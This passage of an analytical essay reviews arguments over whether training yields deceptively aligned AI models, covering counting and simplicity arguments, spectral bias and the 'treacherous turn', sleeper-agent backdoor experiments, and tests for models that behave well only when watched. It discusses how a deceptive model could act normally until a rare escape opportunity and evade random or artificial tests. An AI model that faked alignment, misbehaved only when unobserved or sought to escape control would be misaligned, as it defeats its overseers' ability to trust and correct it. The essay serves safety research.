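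Evan Hubinger, who has argued for years that deceptive models are a serious risk, objects to how Pope sets up the comparison. Pope's honest model "figures out how to do well", but Hubinger thinks this is the hard part. A model could memorise a detailed specification of what training rewards, whereas a deceptive model could work it out from its knowledge of the world, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to do so. Its extra reasoning might then replace something more demanding. Hubinger adds that a model with a memorised specification of reward is not aligned either, so deception remains a concern as long as it is easier to learn than alignment.

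Pope doubts that networks can silently infer so much. He cites the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model that misses such a simple inference seems unlikely to derive the details of its training from an arbitrary goal. He expects researchers to overcome the reversal curse, but takes it as a sign that models are much worse at making inferences they weren't trained to make than at doing what they were trained to do.

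The reversal curse is better evidence about models trained to predict text than about models rewarded for completing long tasks. Pope accepts that networks can learn flexible planning when training requires it. Hubinger considers deception unlikely in models that only predict text and worries more about later training. Their remaining disagreement is whether a model trained to plan would apply that skill to its own training. Doing so would be more useful to the model if its reward depends on the grader's unstated preferences than if it can copy examples of good behaviour.

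### How much a simpler goal saves

Some arguments for deception appeal to the simplicity of the goals that could lead to it instead of their number. Since so many goals would give a model reason to deceive, training could pick a very simple one. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code that would reproduce what the network does, while Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses.

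Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a trillion-parameter model would save by leaving honesty out of its goal. If the model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, so the saving is at most a millionth of the model. But a deceptive model has to represent honesty anyway to fake it, so it saves only the extra parameters needed to point to a complex concept instead of a simple one. Labels for 2^50 concepts need no more than 50 bits each on average, so the saving is perhaps 50 parameters.

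Carlsmith therefore thinks the disadvantage of a deceptive model's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. He adds that both effects could be too small to matter compared with incidental choices such as when to stop training. His 50 bits and the 5.7 bits from Pope's placement count are both small compared with a circuit that fixes hundreds or thousands of bits. The size of the additional circuit matters much more, and nobody has measured it.

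### Which prior applies to networks

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope with a counting argument that does not predict overfitting. He treats a program as an infinite string of random bits. If k particular bits determine what a program does and the rest have no effect, a random string encodes that program with probability 2^(−k). A simple rule that fits the data fixes few bits, while a lookup table fixes many, so the simple rule is more likely.

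For deception, he assumes that all the models share the same world model and planning procedure and differ only in their objective. The simplest aligned objective takes a bits. A deceptive one takes l bits to make the objective long-term and b more to specify which long-term objective it is. Take a = 20, l = 12 and b = 15, for example:

| Objective | Probability |
|---|---|
| Simplest aligned objective | 2^−20 |
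| One particular deceptive objective | 2^−27 |
| All deceptive objectives together | 2^−12 |

The aligned objective is 128 times as likely as any particular deceptive one, but the deceptive ones together are 256 times as likely as the aligned one. This calculation assumes that every choice of the 15 remaining bits gives a goal that motivates deception, and it leaves out the extra reasoning that Pope emphasises. If that reasoning takes c bits, deception is favoured only when l + c < a, so in this example the result reverses if c is more than eight. Pope and Hubinger thus disagree mainly about the sizes of these terms, and neither has measurements of them.

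Belrose objects to the whole framework because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. She thinks a formalism that is clearly wrong for networks is worse than none, and cites research on spectral bias as a description of how real networks behave. Hubinger replies that the count can be adapted to algorithms of a fixed size. He says he uses it to avoid mistakes in reasoning about counts, and considers experiments better evidence.

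The experiments give some support to both approaches. The preference of random networks for short descriptions fits Hubinger's approach, while the failure of ReLU networks on high-frequency modular addition fits Belrose's. Both results concern simple functions, whose complexity researchers can measure directly. We cannot infer from them whether "maximise paperclips" takes fewer bits than "be honest" in a large model.

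Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate place for its objective. They think networks learn many habits tied to particular contexts, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it generated more plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not hack its own server to lower the score. The example shows that an internal score need not lead to coherent scheming, but the system is much less capable of planning than the models Carlsmith has in mind.

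### The argument from frequency

Belrose and Pope argue that spectral bias counts against deceptive models, because a deceptive model would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it has left the test environment and could escape. They make the argument in two sentences, as one of several brief reasons to doubt deception, and say that a later post will discuss inductive biases in more detail. AISafety.info describes this change in behaviour, the "treacherous turn", as a shift between the training data and the test data. It adds that if we could show that a behaviour is high-frequency, we could have some confidence that networks will not learn it by default.

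The preference for low frequencies is well supported for many networks, though it depends on the architecture and the data. The weaker premise is that a sudden change in behaviour is a high-frequency function. A square wave is about the simplest sudden change. It equals 1 for half of each cycle and −1 for the other half, and its Fourier decomposition is

s(x) = (4/π) (sin x + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …)

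The power of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude, so the lowest frequency carries 8/π², or 81%, of the total power, and frequency 3 carries another 9%. A network that had learned only sin x would already have the correct sign everywhere, so spectral bias would make the switch between behaviours gradual but would not prevent it.

The result is different if the model changes its behaviour on only a small part of the input range. The table shows the lowest frequency's share of the variation when the change covers a single interval of each cycle.

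| Share of inputs with changed behaviour | Variation at the lowest frequency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 2% |

An interval of 1% requires more than 50 frequencies to account for 80% of the variation. The frequency argument is therefore stronger if the model would misbehave only in rare situations that closely resemble ordinary ones. It is weaker if most inputs after training look different from those in training, because one broad boundary could then separate the two groups.

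This calculation treats the input as a position on a line, but the later layers of a network work with learned features. Suppose one feature indicates whether the model is being tested. If the model behaves well exactly when this feature is on, its behaviour copies one bit, which has a sensitivity of 1 however many other features there are. If it instead behaves badly only when ten features are all on, the average sensitivity is 10/512, or about 0.02, because its behaviour is the same for almost every combination of features.

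Language models also have to respond to subtle cues in ordinary use. Adding "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question, and "How do I kill a Python process?" needs a very different answer from "How do I kill a python?" Earlier layers can turn a small difference in wording into a large difference in a feature. The network will learn such a feature only if training favours it, but training may do so, since web text discusses AI tests at length. Carlsmith reports that GPT-4 could already explain Hubinger's concept of deceptive alignment, although a model that knows about such tests may not recognise one when it is being tested.

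In his comments, Carlsmith also asked in what sense a deceptive model behaves differently after training, given that it pursues the same goal throughout. A traveller who drives to the airport and then boards a plane takes different actions in pursuit of one goal. If a network chooses actions by predicting their consequences, it may not need a separate mechanism for a treacherous turn, because the same procedure would produce a different action once the opportunity arises. The network would still have to learn that procedure, which could be difficult for other reasons.

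### Comparing deceptive and honest functions

Nobody has shown how to compute the frequency of a behaviour like deception. A commenter on AISafety.info's article objects that it is unclear how to build high-level concepts from low-frequency components, or how to judge whether the result has a low frequency. The commenter therefore finds Belrose's argument too vague, but considers the claim that maximising utility has a short description about as vague.

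Researchers could at least measure a proxy. They could gradually blend a model's hidden states for a test into those for a similar real situation and record how the probability of a harmful action changes, much as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did with images. This would show how abruptly the behaviour changes along one path. The result would depend on the layer, and researchers would first need a model that behaves differently in the two situations.

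Belrose and Pope could reply that their argument only needs to compare an honest model with a deceptive one that behaves the same way throughout training. The honest model can ignore whether it is being tested, so its sensitivity to that feature can be zero, while the deceptive model has to respond to it on some inputs. Since training never rewards the turn itself, even a slight preference for low sensitivity would favour the honest model. This seems to be the best version of the frequency argument, and it avoids having to calculate a spectrum.

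But the comparison assumes the two models are otherwise the same. Hubinger denies this, because he thinks the honest model may need a more complicated specification of good behaviour. The preference might also be very weak, since a rare turn adds only about 0.02 to the average sensitivity in the example with ten features. So the argument gives some reason to expect honest models, but not enough to support a probability of deception as low as 0.1%.

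### Models that act differently in tests

Experiments can test whether networks learn such switches. In the exchange with Belrose, Hubinger cited his work on "sleeper agents". These are language models that researchers deliberately trained to have a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. Further safety training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger reported that some models continued to reason deceptively in writing while training pushed them towards good answers.

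Hubinger first wrote that his results disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. Another participant objected that the researchers had installed the backdoor on purpose, so the results provided little evidence about deception that arises in pursuit of some other goal. Hubinger then called his results strong but not definitive evidence. They show that a large network can learn this kind of backdoor and keep it through further training, so spectral bias does not make such functions unlearnable. But they cannot refute Belrose and Pope's claim that deception is unlikely to emerge by default, because the researchers installed the backdoor deliberately.

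*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen, 2026) describes a way to expose models whose good behaviour depends on being watched. The method fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents that convince it there is no effective oversight, which gives it an incentive to act on preferences it had been hiding. The method does not require readable reasoning or highly realistic tests. If a model misbehaves only after this training, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on a belief about oversight, much like the single feature in the sensitivity example. To check that the documents did not themselves teach the model to misbehave, one could train a second copy on similar documents that describe effective oversight.

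Even if a model learned to act differently in tests without anyone intending it, it may not be deceptive in Carlsmith's sense, which requires behaving well in order to gain power later. It might want reward and behave well only when it expects someone to grade it, or it might imitate how people in its training text behave during exams. Carlsmith proposes "honest tests" to help distinguish these motives, such as truthfully offering a model resources to use as it likes. A model that only wants reward should respond to a genuine offer of reward for revealing its goals, while a deceptive model may suspect a trap or prefer to wait.

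A test that finds no difference is also hard to interpret. According to Carlsmith, a deceptive model that avoids sabotage could act exactly like a reward-seeking one until it sees a clear opportunity to escape. Random tests could easily miss that opportunity. If it occurs in one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of never including it. Even if a test did include it, a model that recognises artificial tests might not react.
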